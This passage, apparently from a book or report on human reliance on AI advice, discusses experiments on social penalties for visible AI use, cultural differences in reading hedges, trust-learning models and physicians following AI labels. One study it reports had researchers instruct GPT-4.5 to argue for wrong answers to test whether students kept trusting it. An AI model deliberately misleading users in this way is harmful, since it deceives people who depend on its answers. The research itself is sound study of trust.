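Disapproval changes reliance only if people give up useful advice to avoid being disapproved of. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) tested this in a real job. In July 2025 he hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online job platform, to sort blurred photographs into 16 categories such as bear, boat and oven. Each worker sorted 50 images for $10. For each image, they chose a category, then saw the AI's recommendation and could switch to it if it differed from theirs. Almog told them the AI was right 85% of the time.

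The workers also had a reason to care about their image, because a human resources specialist would score each of them and 30% would get a second job at double the pay. Almog told one group that the specialist would see only their final accuracy. He told a second group that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. He told a third group the same as the second, and added that the specialist knew all candidates had passed a careful screening and had a good record on the platform.

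Every worker knew that the specialist had been told to pick the people who would be most accurate in another session of the same task with the same AI. Under those instructions, no worker had anything to gain by appearing independent of the AI.

The second and third groups behaved almost identically, so Almog combined them:

| | AI use private | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
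| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final answer right | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who matched or beat the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers switched answers less often and made more mistakes when the specialist could see their reliance on AI, even though the specialist could also see their mistakes. The workers spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but were no more accurate on them.

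Workers whose AI use was visible did not become better at choosing when to switch either. Almog simulated what would have happened if workers whose AI use was private had randomly refused 14% of the recommendations they accepted. Their average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost exactly the 20.3 points that workers gained when their AI use was visible. Random refusals lower RAIR and raise RSR, as pride or caution would in an expert.

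The reassurance about the workers' records made no detectable difference. Switching fell by 4.6 percentage points with the reassurance and 4.0 without it. Almog had expected it to help, because a worker whose quality is already known has less to prove. But several workers said the message had raised the specialist's expectations and that they tried to meet them by using less AI. Telling an evaluator that a worker is good may therefore add to the pressure it was supposed to relieve. A reputation built over years could still have a different effect from a sentence in the instructions.

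To find out what the workers feared, Almog let them choose one trait to emphasise in the public feedback on their profiles. When the feedback would not show their level of AI use, 57.3% chose effort, 30.8% skill and 11.9% confidence in their own judgment. When workers expected it to show whether they had used more AI than average, the share choosing confidence rose to 25.8%, though effort was still the most popular choice. He concludes that workers fear looking unsure of their own judgment. That is plausible, but the second group also read a reminder that heavy AI use might worry future employers and that the trait they chose could help to address this. Some may have picked confidence because it seemed the best answer to that worry.

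People will also give up accuracy to avoid a slightly awkward moment with a stranger, even when no job depends on it. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), an earlier online experiment with 220 people, used the same kind of task and paid a bonus only for accuracy. Everyone joined a video call of a minute or two at the end to learn whether they had won the bonus. Some participants knew in advance that the caller would also compare their use of AI with other people's. These participants used the AI 4.5 percentage points less often than the others and were 2.7 points less accurate. The effect was stronger among participants from ethnic minorities, but the Upwork experiment found no such difference, so the difference may have been due to chance.

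### A threshold for switching to the AI

Almog's model represents this behaviour with one extra term. Let $p$ be a worker's confidence that her first answer is right, and $\kappa$ the probability that the AI's answer is right. If they disagree and she switches, her expected accuracy on that image changes by $\kappa - p$. When the evaluator sees only accuracy, she should switch if

$$p \le \kappa.$$

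Now suppose the evaluator also sees how often she switches. Write the evaluator's score as $S(a, r)$, where $a$ is her accuracy and $r$ is her reliance, the share of all images on which she switched. For one more switch, the change in her score is proportional to

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a}(\kappa - p) + \frac{\partial S}{\partial r}.$$

The first part is the reward for being more accurate, and the second is the evaluator's reaction to the switch itself. She should switch if the total is not negative. Dividing by $\partial S/\partial a$, which is positive because evaluators like accuracy, gives

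$$p \le \kappa - \lambda, \qquad \text{where} \qquad \lambda = -\frac{\partial S/\partial r}{\partial S/\partial a}.$$

The reliance penalty $\lambda$ is the accuracy a worker will give up to avoid being seen to rely on the AI. If $\kappa = 0.85$ and $\lambda = 0.10$, the confidence below which she switches to the AI's answer falls from 0.85 in private to 0.75 in public. If she is 70% sure of her own answer, she switches in both settings. If she is 80% sure, she switches in private but keeps her answer in public, which lowers her expected accuracy by 5 percentage points.

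Some evaluators reward AI use, as Reif's frequent AI users seemed to when they hired daily users. In that case, $\lambda$ is negative. With $\lambda = -0.10$, the threshold rises to 0.95, and a worker who is 90% sure of her answer drops it for an AI answer that is only 85% likely to be right, lowering her chance of being right by 5 percentage points. A manager who praises staff for using AI can therefore reduce accuracy as much as one who criticizes them for it, but through overreliance instead of underreliance.

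Small penalties do little harm in this model because they affect only close calls. Suppose a worker has 20 disagreements with the AI in which her confidence is spread evenly between 0.75 and 0.85. With $\lambda = 0.10$, she keeps all 20 answers, gives up an average of 0.05 in the chance of being right on each, and makes one extra mistake. If $\lambda$ doubles to 0.20 and her disagreements continue at the same density down to a confidence of 0.65, she keeps 40 answers, gives up an average of 0.10 on each, and makes four extra mistakes, so doubling the penalty quadruples the number of extra mistakes.

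Almog's experiment also gives a rough idea of how large $\lambda$ can be. He asked 93 of the rehired workers to score profiles of other workers. Part of their pay depended on how well a worker they had scored highly then performed. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point, and each extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36. This implies a penalty of $\lambda = 0.36/1 = 0.36$, which would put the threshold at 0.49. A worker who expected such an evaluator would keep almost any answer that she thought more likely to be right than wrong.

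These evaluators were not necessarily prejudiced. If two people both reach 80% accuracy, the one who needed less help is probably better at the task unaided. But the second job came with the same AI, so unaided skill mattered much less than final accuracy.

The model's weak point is its assumption that workers first give up the switches with the smallest expected gain. With a penalty of $\lambda$, no abandoned switch should reduce expected accuracy by more than $\lambda$. In the experiment, accuracy fell by 2.7 points while switching fell by 4.3, so workers lost roughly 0.6 of a correct answer per abandoned switch. That is far more than 0.10 and also more than 0.36. Together with Almog's simulation, this suggests that workers became more reluctant to switch in general, even when their first answer was little better than a guess. The model predicts the direction of the effect correctly but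 probably understates the loss of accuracy.

Almog's version also simplifies by assuming that workers stay just as sure of their own answers when they learn that the AI disagrees, which is probably true of most people looking at a blurred photograph. A worker should become less sure, because only one of two conflicting answers can be right. With that adjustment, if her errors and the AI's are independent and spread evenly over the 16 categories, the private threshold is still 0.85, but a penalty of 0.10 lowers it only to about 0.82.

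For the radiologist, $\lambda$ depends on who can see how she responds to the flags. If the hospital circulated each doctor's rate of agreement with the AI, $\lambda$ would be larger in a department that admires independence and negative in one that admires efficiency. The man with the headache is alone with his phone, so his $\lambda$ is probably close to zero. He therefore has no social reason to reject the assistant's advice, which helps him when the advice is right but not when it is wrong.

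### Is the penalty fading?

The penalty might disappear as more people use AI. In Reif's experiments, frequent AI users were less likely to see other users as lazy. Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, a podcast page from the researchers' own university, reports that the bias disappears when the evaluator is a frequent user. If, for example, evaluators who rarely use AI apply a penalty of 0.10 and frequent users apply one of −0.05, the average penalty would be zero when two thirds of evaluators are frequent users. Above that share, using AI would help a worker's reputation.

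This calculation assumes that people become more tolerant when they start to use AI. Frequent users may instead be people who approved of AI from the start. If so, later adopters could use it every day and still look down on others who do. Almog's results point that way. His evaluators had just done the same job with the same AI, knowing that someone would judge them for using it. Of the 70 whose scores clearly depended on AI use, 69 gave lower scores for it.

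In the newest survey of patients, doctors still faced a penalty for using AI. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,030 US adults in November 2025. Participants rated doctors who advertised that they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who advertised that they never did. They were also less willing to book an appointment with the doctors who advertised AI use, follow their treatment plans or travel to see them.

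The penalty was larger among participants under 45, although younger people tend to be more familiar with AI. If familiarity alone removed the stigma, we would expect a smaller penalty in this group. The researchers suggest that familiarity may make people more aware of AI's limitations. They had not planned this analysis, so the age difference needs confirming.

This survey and the one from January 2025 don't show a trend, because they used different comparison groups. The January survey compared doctors who used AI with doctors who said nothing about it, and this one compared them with doctors who said they never used it. A doctor who says they never use AI may attract people who dislike it, which would make the penalty for using AI look larger even if attitudes had not changed.

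At work, the penalty for using AI may go beyond low opinions. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour*, published in June 2026, found that people gave less help to coworkers who worked with AI, because they saw these coworkers as dependent on it. Someone who loses her colleagues' help has more reason to ask the AI next time, which could make her look even more dependent.

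The Singapore clinic is the most hopeful case. Its doctors spoke openly about using the tool, shared stories of its successes and took the clinic's support as a reason to trust it. But the clinic had built the AI into everyone's routine, so using it said little about any one doctor's ability. Choosing to consult a chatbot about a patient reveals more about a physician, and colleagues may continue to think less of her for it long after tools like the clinic's have become ordinary. To test this, researchers would have to repeat one of these experiments every year with the same wording and comparison group.

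## Culture and language

Unlike a workplace's norms, culture and language stay with people when they change jobs. Suppose a man in Osaka and a man in Ohio each ask a phone assistant about a headache, and each reads that it is probably due to tension. They may differ in how they feel about AI, whether they act on the answer, and how much doubt they read into "probably". All three are often called cultural differences, but each needs separate evidence because two countries can differ in one and not in the others.

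### What attitude surveys measure

Most of the evidence is about how people feel about AI. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries and reports that excitement and nervousness about AI are now almost equally common worldwide, often in the same people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several large surveys, describes Southeast Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic and North America and Europe as more sceptical.

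Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, with funding from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The clearest divide was between advanced economies and emerging ones, such as India, Nigeria and Poland:

| | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
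|---|---|---|
| Trust AI systems | 57% | 39% |
| Accept their use | 84% | 65% |
| Use AI regularly | 80% | 58% |
| Have had some training in AI | 50% | 32% |
| Say they can use AI effectively | 74% | 51% |

None of these figures measures reliance, because nobody in the survey received any advice to follow or reject.

The country averages also combine answers about different uses of AI. Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to questions about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. This is a sensible way to cover a broad subject, but we can learn little about the phone assistant from a country's overall score.

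People's use of AI can rise while their trust in it falls, so predicting use from trust can get the direction of change wrong. In 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in late 2022, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while trust in AI fell in most of them.

The survey's closest measure of reliance is a question for employees. Two in three said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, but these answers are self-reported and don't show how often the output was wrong.

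### How readers interpret doubt

Conventions for expressing doubt vary between languages. Japanese speakers routinely use phrases like "I think" and "maybe", while German and Mandarin speakers tend to sound more certain. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied whether language models follow these conventions and how readers interpret their output.

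The researchers first gave three models 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in each of five languages: English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The prompts included examples that led the models to add a phrase expressing a level of certainty. Native or advanced speakers then sorted GPT-4o's phrases into weak ("I think"), moderate ("It is most likely") and strong ("I am 100% sure it is"). The researchers trained classifiers on those judgments to sort the other two models' phrases.

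GPT-4o broadly followed each language's habits. It hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers and used confident phrases in 42% of its English answers, 53% of its German answers and 80% of its Mandarin answers. It was only slightly more accurate when it used confident phrases, and about 15% of the answers with these phrases were wrong.

In the second part, Rathi and colleagues tested 45 readers for each of three language pairs, English with French, German or Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few hedges in it. Each participant saw 60 hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, half in English and half in the other language. Below each question, participants saw only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. Because the AI's answer was hidden, they had to decide mostly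 from the wording and their own knowledge.

Participants relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English whether the phrase was weak, moderate or strong. They discounted the Japanese hedges, so the model's more cautious wording did not make them correspondingly cautious.

To estimate the danger, the researchers multiplied how often people relied on strong phrases by how often GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong:

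$$\text{overreliance risk} = P(\text{rely} \mid \text{strong}) \times P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{strong}).$$

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strong phrases | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Strongly worded answers were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The risk in Japanese was almost 1.6 times the risk in English. Readers relied on strong phrases 1.19 times as often in Japanese, but the larger part of the difference came from GPT-4o's strongly worded answers, which were wrong 1.32 times as often.

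The measure also doesn't account for how often a model uses strong phrases. In English, GPT-4o used them in 42% of answers, so a reader would follow about 3 confident errors per 100 answers (0.42 × 7.5). The Japanese total would be the same if 27% of answers had strong phrases. Since 59% of the Japanese answers were hedged, the true share was at most 41%, but it could be above or below 27%. Japanese readers would also follow some wrong answers among the hedged ones. The results show that hedging gives less protection in Japanese than an English speaker would expect, but they don't establish the total risk in either language.

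Readers may be right to discount a hedge in Japanese. If most sentences contain one out of politeness, it carries little information about doubt. A developer who tests a cautious phrase on English speakers is mistaken to assume that its translation will make Japanese users equally careful.

### Why bilingual participants help

Rathi and colleagues tested each bilingual participant in both languages, so the participant's background was the same in both halves of the experiment. If they had instead compared people in Japan with people in the United States, any difference could have come from age, schooling, income, experience with AI or general trust in technology. They also randomised which language came first, so practice and tiredness should affect both languages about equally.

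The design has limitations. People whose English is weaker than their Japanese may miss subtle expressions of doubt in English, and switching languages may also remind them of the social norms associated with each. Bilingual people who take online surveys may not read Japanese as other Japanese speakers do. The English figure in the table is an average over all three groups, so the cleanest evidence comes from comparing each group's non-English answers with its own English answers. That comparison also showed more reliance in Japanese.

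Translation could also have affected the error rates. Google's software translated the exam questions into French, German and Mandarin, whereas people had checked the Japanese version. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, got only 23% of the German questions right, worse than guessing among four options. Its estimated risk of 47.5% in German probably reflects a fault in the test more than an effect of the language.

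All three models date from May or July 2024, so today's models probably make fewer errors on such questions. That would lower the risk in every language but would not change how people read a hedge. The prompts differ more from ordinary use, because they forced the models to express confidence. Models rarely do so unprompted, and people rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones.

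### AI knowledge and reliance in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people used advice, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then usually received advice, labelled as coming from a human analyst or an AI, and could switch their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong in each round.

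The researchers also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1. Familiarity and experience each made up 40% of the score, and two quiz questions made up the other 20%. The questions were so hard that only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both fully right.

People with the least background switched to follow the AI in 20% of rounds, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. In their account, beginners are wary of AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and the most knowledgeable are more selective.

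These rates understate how often people switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed with it, because they count every round with AI advice. There were only two possible answers, so if half the advice was wrong, about half of it would have agreed with the participant's first answer. A rate of 25% would then mean that people switched in about half of their disagreements with the AI.

The curve comes from an equation in which the log-odds of switching depend on a person's background score $b$:

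$$\log\frac{P(\text{switch})}{1-P(\text{switch})} = c + 1.289\,b - 1.547\,b^2.$$

Here $c$ covers everything else, such as age and the difficulty of the round. The right side is highest where its slope, $1.289 - 3.094\,b$, is zero, at $b \approx 0.42$. From 20% at $b = 0$, the curve rises to 25% at the peak and falls to 16% at $b = 1$. But the highest score in the sample was 0.86, where the equation gives about 19%, almost the same as for complete beginners. The raw averages also rise and then fall, so there probably is a hump, but the drop at the expert end is smaller than the headline figures suggest. About three quarters of participants scored below 0.32, so the falling side of the curve is based on a minority of them.

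Switching to correct advice is a good decision, so switching is not the same as automation bias either. Horowitz and Kahn found some evidence that knowledge of AI improves these decisions. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected an error rather than introduced one rose from about half to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

The experiment took place in nine countries, but the curve compares people within the same country who know different amounts about AI. The equation gives each country its own constant, which absorbs any difference in average switching between, say, Sweden and China, so the curve is not a finding about national culture.

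### Email drafts in Japan and the United States

Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) compare two countries more directly in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*. They asked full-time workers in Japan and the United States to write three emails to a supervisor in their own language. The emails asked for a favour, disagreed with a decision or refused a task. Participants wrote the first without help. For the other two, they could click a button for an AI draft, which they could edit or ignore.

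One draft was "low-context", meaning it stated things directly, as Americans tend to do. The other was "high-context", with the indirect and apologetic style more usual in Japan. Its request for leave at short notice included the words "I apologize for this selfish request".

The researchers measured reliance as the share of words in the final email that came from the draft. The 86 Japanese participants in the analysis averaged 0.904 with the high-context draft and 0.869 with the low-context one. The 89 Americans averaged 0.937 with the high-context draft and 0.945 with the low-context one, a difference that was not significant.

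The Japanese result is statistically solid but small. In a 150-word email, it amounts to about five more words written by the participant. Sakai and colleagues suggest that a blunt email to a superior carries more social risk in Japan than an overly polite one does in America. That is plausible, but translation may also have contributed. Gemini wrote the direct draft for the leave request from an English prompt, and Japanese participants read a translation, which may have sounded slightly unnatural even after a native speaker corrected it. The Americans also kept almost everything, so any preference for the direct draft would have been hard to detect.

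Both groups kept most of a draft that did not match their own style. The Japanese participants' emails lost 3.7 markers of indirectness or politeness per 100 words with the direct draft, and the Americans' emails gained 4.9 with the indirect one. Drafts that matched a group's style changed its emails by about half a marker or less. The high retention makes this result almost automatic, because someone who keeps nine tenths of a draft will end up with its style, and the mismatched draft was further from the style they started with.

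The Americans who used the AI drafts kept more of them than the Japanese did, but far fewer Americans used them, so which country relied more on AI depends on whether you count the decision to ask for a draft. Of the otherwise eligible participants, 96.6% of the Japanese and 64.0% of the Americans asked for a draft both times, and the researchers analysed only those people. They therefore compared how much text was kept by almost all the Japanese participants and by the Americans most willing to use AI.

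Sakai and colleagues think attitudes might explain the gap in asking. They cite *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), in which 50% of Americans and 28% of Japanese people were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life. But with only two countries, even an unrelated difference in attitudes has an even chance of pointing the same way as the difference in behaviour. Some of the Americans who refused the drafts also gave the more specific reason that they wanted the email to express how they really felt.

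### The case for national culture scores

Some researchers want to predict such differences from scores for whole countries. The best-known scores, from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, include uncertainty avoidance (how uncomfortable people are with ambiguity), power distance (how far people accept unequal power) and individualism, as opposed to collectivism.

Cummings-Koether, Durner and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argue that cultural values shape people's trust in AI, which in turn shapes what they delegate to it. They expect people in countries with high uncertainty avoidance to prefer predictable, rule-based systems, and group norms to matter more in collectivist countries. They also cite research on hotel service robots in which how strongly trust was linked to acceptance varied with cultural values.

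The practical argument is that a company may want to introduce a health assistant in a country where nobody has run an experiment. In the simplest model, a country's average reliance is

$$R_c = \alpha + \beta H_c,$$

where $H_c$ is its published score on, say, uncertainty avoidance. Researchers could estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from countries that do have experiments and use them to predict reliance in the new one. A rough prediction costs almost nothing, and could easily be better than assuming that everyone behaves like an American.

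Cummings-Koether and colleagues' pilot data can't show whether such a prediction would work, because the 21 participants were eight Germans and just 13 people from eight other nationalities.

### Variation, translation and exposure

A national score is an average, and people in the same country vary a lot. Gillespie and colleagues found more trust in AI among people who were younger, richer, university-educated or trained in AI. Suppose that when people disagree with an AI, they follow it 50% of the time on average in one country and 55% in another, and that the standard deviation between individuals is 20 percentage points in both. If both distributions are normal, a random person from the second country relies on AI more than a random person from the first only about 57% of the time. A national score would therefore hardly help an assistant judge how much one user relies on AI, though it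 might help a company plan for a whole country.

It can also be unclear what a score measures. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, placed ten countries on a scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), using World Values Survey questions on subjects such as divorce, religion and obedience. Japan was the most individualist at 4.07, ahead of the United States at 3.52. Yet Sakai and colleagues treat Japan as a collectivist country, and their participants' unaided emails fitted that description. Both can be right, because a person may approve of divorce and still apologise at length to a boss. A single collectivism score hides this difference, so a prediction about reliance could change direction depending on which questions the score includes.

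Translation makes this worse. Gillespie and colleagues had separate translators put each questionnaire into the local language and back into English. This catches wrong words, but is less likely to catch correct translations that sound stronger or weaker than the original. The Japanese hedges show how this can happen, and the strength of "somewhat agree" may vary across languages at least as much as that of "I think".

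The advice itself can differ between countries as well. Jeripity Venkata gave three AI models personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, from users in the same ten countries. The models' advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers on the five-point scale, and 1.85 points more for Nigeria. Other AI models scored the advice and agreed only moderately, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. But if Nigerians rejected such advice more often than Americans, it might be because the advice suited them less, even if both groups trusted AI equally.

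The most serious objection to cultural explanations is that culture, wealth and exposure to AI vary together. People in emerging economies reported more trust in AI than people in advanced ones, but also more use and training. Horowitz and Kahn's curve shows how exposure alone could produce a national difference. If three countries had identical cultures, but everyone in them had background scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 respectively, and the switching rate at zero were 20%, their equation would give rates of about 22%, 25% and 22%. Someone who knew only the first two rates might wrongly attribute the gap to culture.

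Gillespie and colleagues report that the differences between the two groups of economies remain after adjusting for age and education, but those adjustments don't remove the effect of exposure to AI. Adjusting for exposure too could hide part of culture's effect, because a culture that welcomes new technology may influence people partly by leading them to use AI more. More participants wouldn't help much, because an experiment in nine countries has only nine values of $H_c$.

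A person's language and her own experience with AI are therefore better inputs for predicting what she will do than a score for her country. Both are easy to ask about, and each has some direct evidence behind it. A national score is a reasonable first guess when nothing else is available, provided that local data can quickly change it. An assistant that adapted to its users based on the score alone would risk stereotyping them.

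None of this shows whether radiologists in two countries differ more than a radiologist and a patient in the same town. Even the malpractice experiments compared American lay people with German physicians, so country and profession changed together. An experiment could answer the question by giving radiologists and lay people in Osaka and Ohio the same scans and the same AI advice. It would also need some bilingual participants in each group, to show how much of any difference between the two places came from the wording.

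## How people learn whether to rely on an AI

People gain experience with an AI each time they find out whether its advice was right. A radiologist, for example, decides which of her AI tool's flags to act on based on how reliable she believes it is. She sees the outcomes of some of those decisions and revises her belief, which then affects how she reads later scans. People also learn from colleagues, but it is easier to start with someone who learns alone.

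The outcomes she sees depend on the setting. If she acts on a flag and the patient has a biopsy, she learns within days whether the area was a tumour. If she dismisses the flag, she usually orders no test and may hear nothing unless the patient comes back with symptoms. The man with the headache learns even less. Most headaches go away, so if the assistant says tension is the cause and he feels better by Friday, he will probably credit the advice, even if the cause was something else.

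### A model with two running totals

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe this kind of learning with two running totals, $\alpha$ for good experiences and $\beta$ for bad ones. Predicted trust is

$$T = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta},$$

which is the mean of a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the values from 0 to 1. Each success adds a weight $w_s$ to $\alpha$, and each failure adds a weight $w_f$ to $\beta$. After $S$ successes and $F$ failures,

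$$\alpha = \alpha_0 + w_s S, \qquad \beta = \beta_0 + w_f F.$$

The starting totals $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ represent what the person believed beforehand. Guo and Yang estimate these totals and the two weights separately for each person.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 20 are wrong. Let both totals start at 1, so that trust starts at 0.5, and let a failure count three times as much as a success ($w_s = 1$, $w_f = 3$). Three people with these same weights could end up with very different levels of trust:

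| What the person does | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks all 100 answers | 1 + 80 = 81 | 1 + 3 × 20 = 61 | 81/142 = 0.57 |
| Checks 10 answers, finds 2 wrong and ignores the other 90 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 1 + 3 × 2 = 7 | 9/16 = 0.56 |
| Notices 2 errors and assumes the other 98 answers were right | 1 + 98 = 99 | 1 + 3 × 2 = 7 | 99/106 = 0.93 |

None of them ends at 0.80, the assistant's true accuracy. The person who checks everything ends too low because each error counts three times, and more checking would not help. If the assistant's accuracy is $r$, trust settles in the long run at

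$$\frac{r w_s}{r w_s + (1-r) w_f} = \frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.6} \approx 0.57,$$

which equals $r$ only if the two weights are the same (or the assistant is always right or always wrong). The person who notices two errors ends too high because she counts 18 wrong answers as successes. Seeing few outcomes is not what misleads her, since the person who checked only ten answers ended up almost level with the one who checked them all. The damage comes from assuming that an answer was right because nothing seemed to go wrong. Someone who noticed seven or eight of the 20 errors would end close to 0.80, but only because two mistakes happened to cancel out.

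Trust of 0.57 may still be reasonable. The model predicts how much trust people report on a scale from none to complete, which may differ from how accurate they think the system is. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, people have reason to be warier than the system's accuracy alone would suggest.

The model also implies that a failure lowers trust more when it comes early. After ten successes in a row, trust is 11/12, or 0.92. One failure cuts it to 0.73, and it takes another 33 successes in a row to return to 0.92. After 100 successes, one failure lowers trust only from 0.99 to 0.96. This stability is useful while the tool stays the same, as Guo and Yang assume it does. But if a software update makes the tool worse, its most experienced users will be the slowest to lose trust in it.

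Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people in a simulated surveillance mission. Each person steered four drones and looked for threats in the drones' images, helped by an automatic detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. The model used each person's first ten reports, and one in every ten after that, to predict the rest. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. For most participants, failures affected trust more than successes did.

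The model fit some participants poorly. Four almost always reported very low trust, however well the drones did, and some others' trust rose and fell in ways the model could not capture. The model also assumes that people learn immediately after every task whether the system succeeded, which happens in a drone simulator but in very few hospitals.

### When distrust hides the evidence

Selective feedback means that a person's own decisions determine which outcomes they see. It makes distrust harder to correct than excessive trust.

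With the same assistant and weights, suppose the man keeps asking questions only while his trust is at least 0.5. If the first answer is wrong and he finds out, his trust falls to 1/5, he stops asking, and he never learns that the assistant is right 80% of the time. A mistake on the second or third answer would also make him quit. The chance of at least one mistake in three answers is $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%, so about half of the people who follow this rule would give up on a fairly good assistant within three answers. Someone who trusts it too much keeps using it and has more chances to discover its errors.

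The radiologist's setting helps her learn whether to rely on her tool. It flags scans even when she doesn't trust it, so she can keep comparing its flags with what later happens to her patients. But she still sees more evidence when she agrees with the tool, because a flag she accepts usually leads to a biopsy.

### Learning from corrected answers

If people learn well when they can see outcomes, showing them more outcomes should help them judge when to rely on an AI. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this under nearly ideal conditions in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. Depending on the student, it was right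 in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and students learned the correct answer after each one.

In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the student. If it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 95% of students changed their minds, compared with 80% if it had been right in half of them and 61% if it had always been wrong. The students had therefore learned from the model's record, but most still changed their minds when it had been wrong all four times. This is partly because they had been very unsure about the fifth question. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

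Without feedback, this learning disappeared. Jones and colleagues report that, across their four experiments, people who received feedback on the correct answers sided with a consistently helpful assistant 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. For people who received none, the figures were 38% and 48%. Trust also tended to start high and fall when people saw errors. Guo and Yang's participants also tended to start out trusting, with $\alpha_0$ larger than $\beta_0$ on average.

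The students who used the unhelpful assistant noticed that it was often wrong, but they could not tell why. They rated it about equally likely to have made honest mistakes and to have been instructed to mislead them. The difference matters because an assistant that is weak at physics might still be good at cooking, while one told to deceive them is not safe to ask about anything.

Outside a laboratory, feedback is rarely this good. People usually ask an AI about things they don't know, so they find it hard to spot its errors. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, and a job application can fail for many reasons besides the AI's help with the covering letter.

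### Physicians and a useless label

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians feedback that was immediate but harder to interpret. In two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, each participant treated 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

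The labels were worthless, because recovery did not depend on them at all. In the first experiment the drug worked equally well for both groups, and in the second it did nothing for either. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the right answer as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it:

| | Experiment 1, high | Experiment 1, low | Experiment 2, high | Experiment 2, low |
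|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery rate without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Patients the physicians treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Physicians' effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Right answer | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. One reason may be that following a label produced evidence in its favour. In the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "high" patients and 17 of the 30 "low" ones. At the true rates, about 19 of the "high" patients and 14 of the "low" ones would recover. A physician who counted recoveries under each label would conclude the AI was right, although the "low" group did worse only because fewer of its patients got the drug.

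The correct comparison is between treated patients in the two groups, but even a physician who made it would have had little evidence. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the margin of error on the difference in recovery rates is about ±28 percentage points, which is too wide to rule out a moderately useful label. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been sensible to defer to the AI. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them that the AI was untested, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to.

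The physicians' errors in the second experiment are harder to excuse. The average physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and treated and untreated patients recovered at the same rate. The margin of error is about 23 points, much smaller than the benefits of 47 and 68 points that the physicians reported. Some physicians may have misread the question and reported how many treated patients recovered, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway. Ratings for "high" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, as we would expect from that mistake. It would explain the high ratings but not the gap between the two groups' ratings.

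No group saw the same labels from another source, so the experiments do not show that an AI's label is especially hard to unlearn. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern among members of the public without presenting the classification as an AI's. In the first experiment with physicians, attitudes to AI made no significant difference to how often they gave the drug. Any official-looking classification might have had the same effect.

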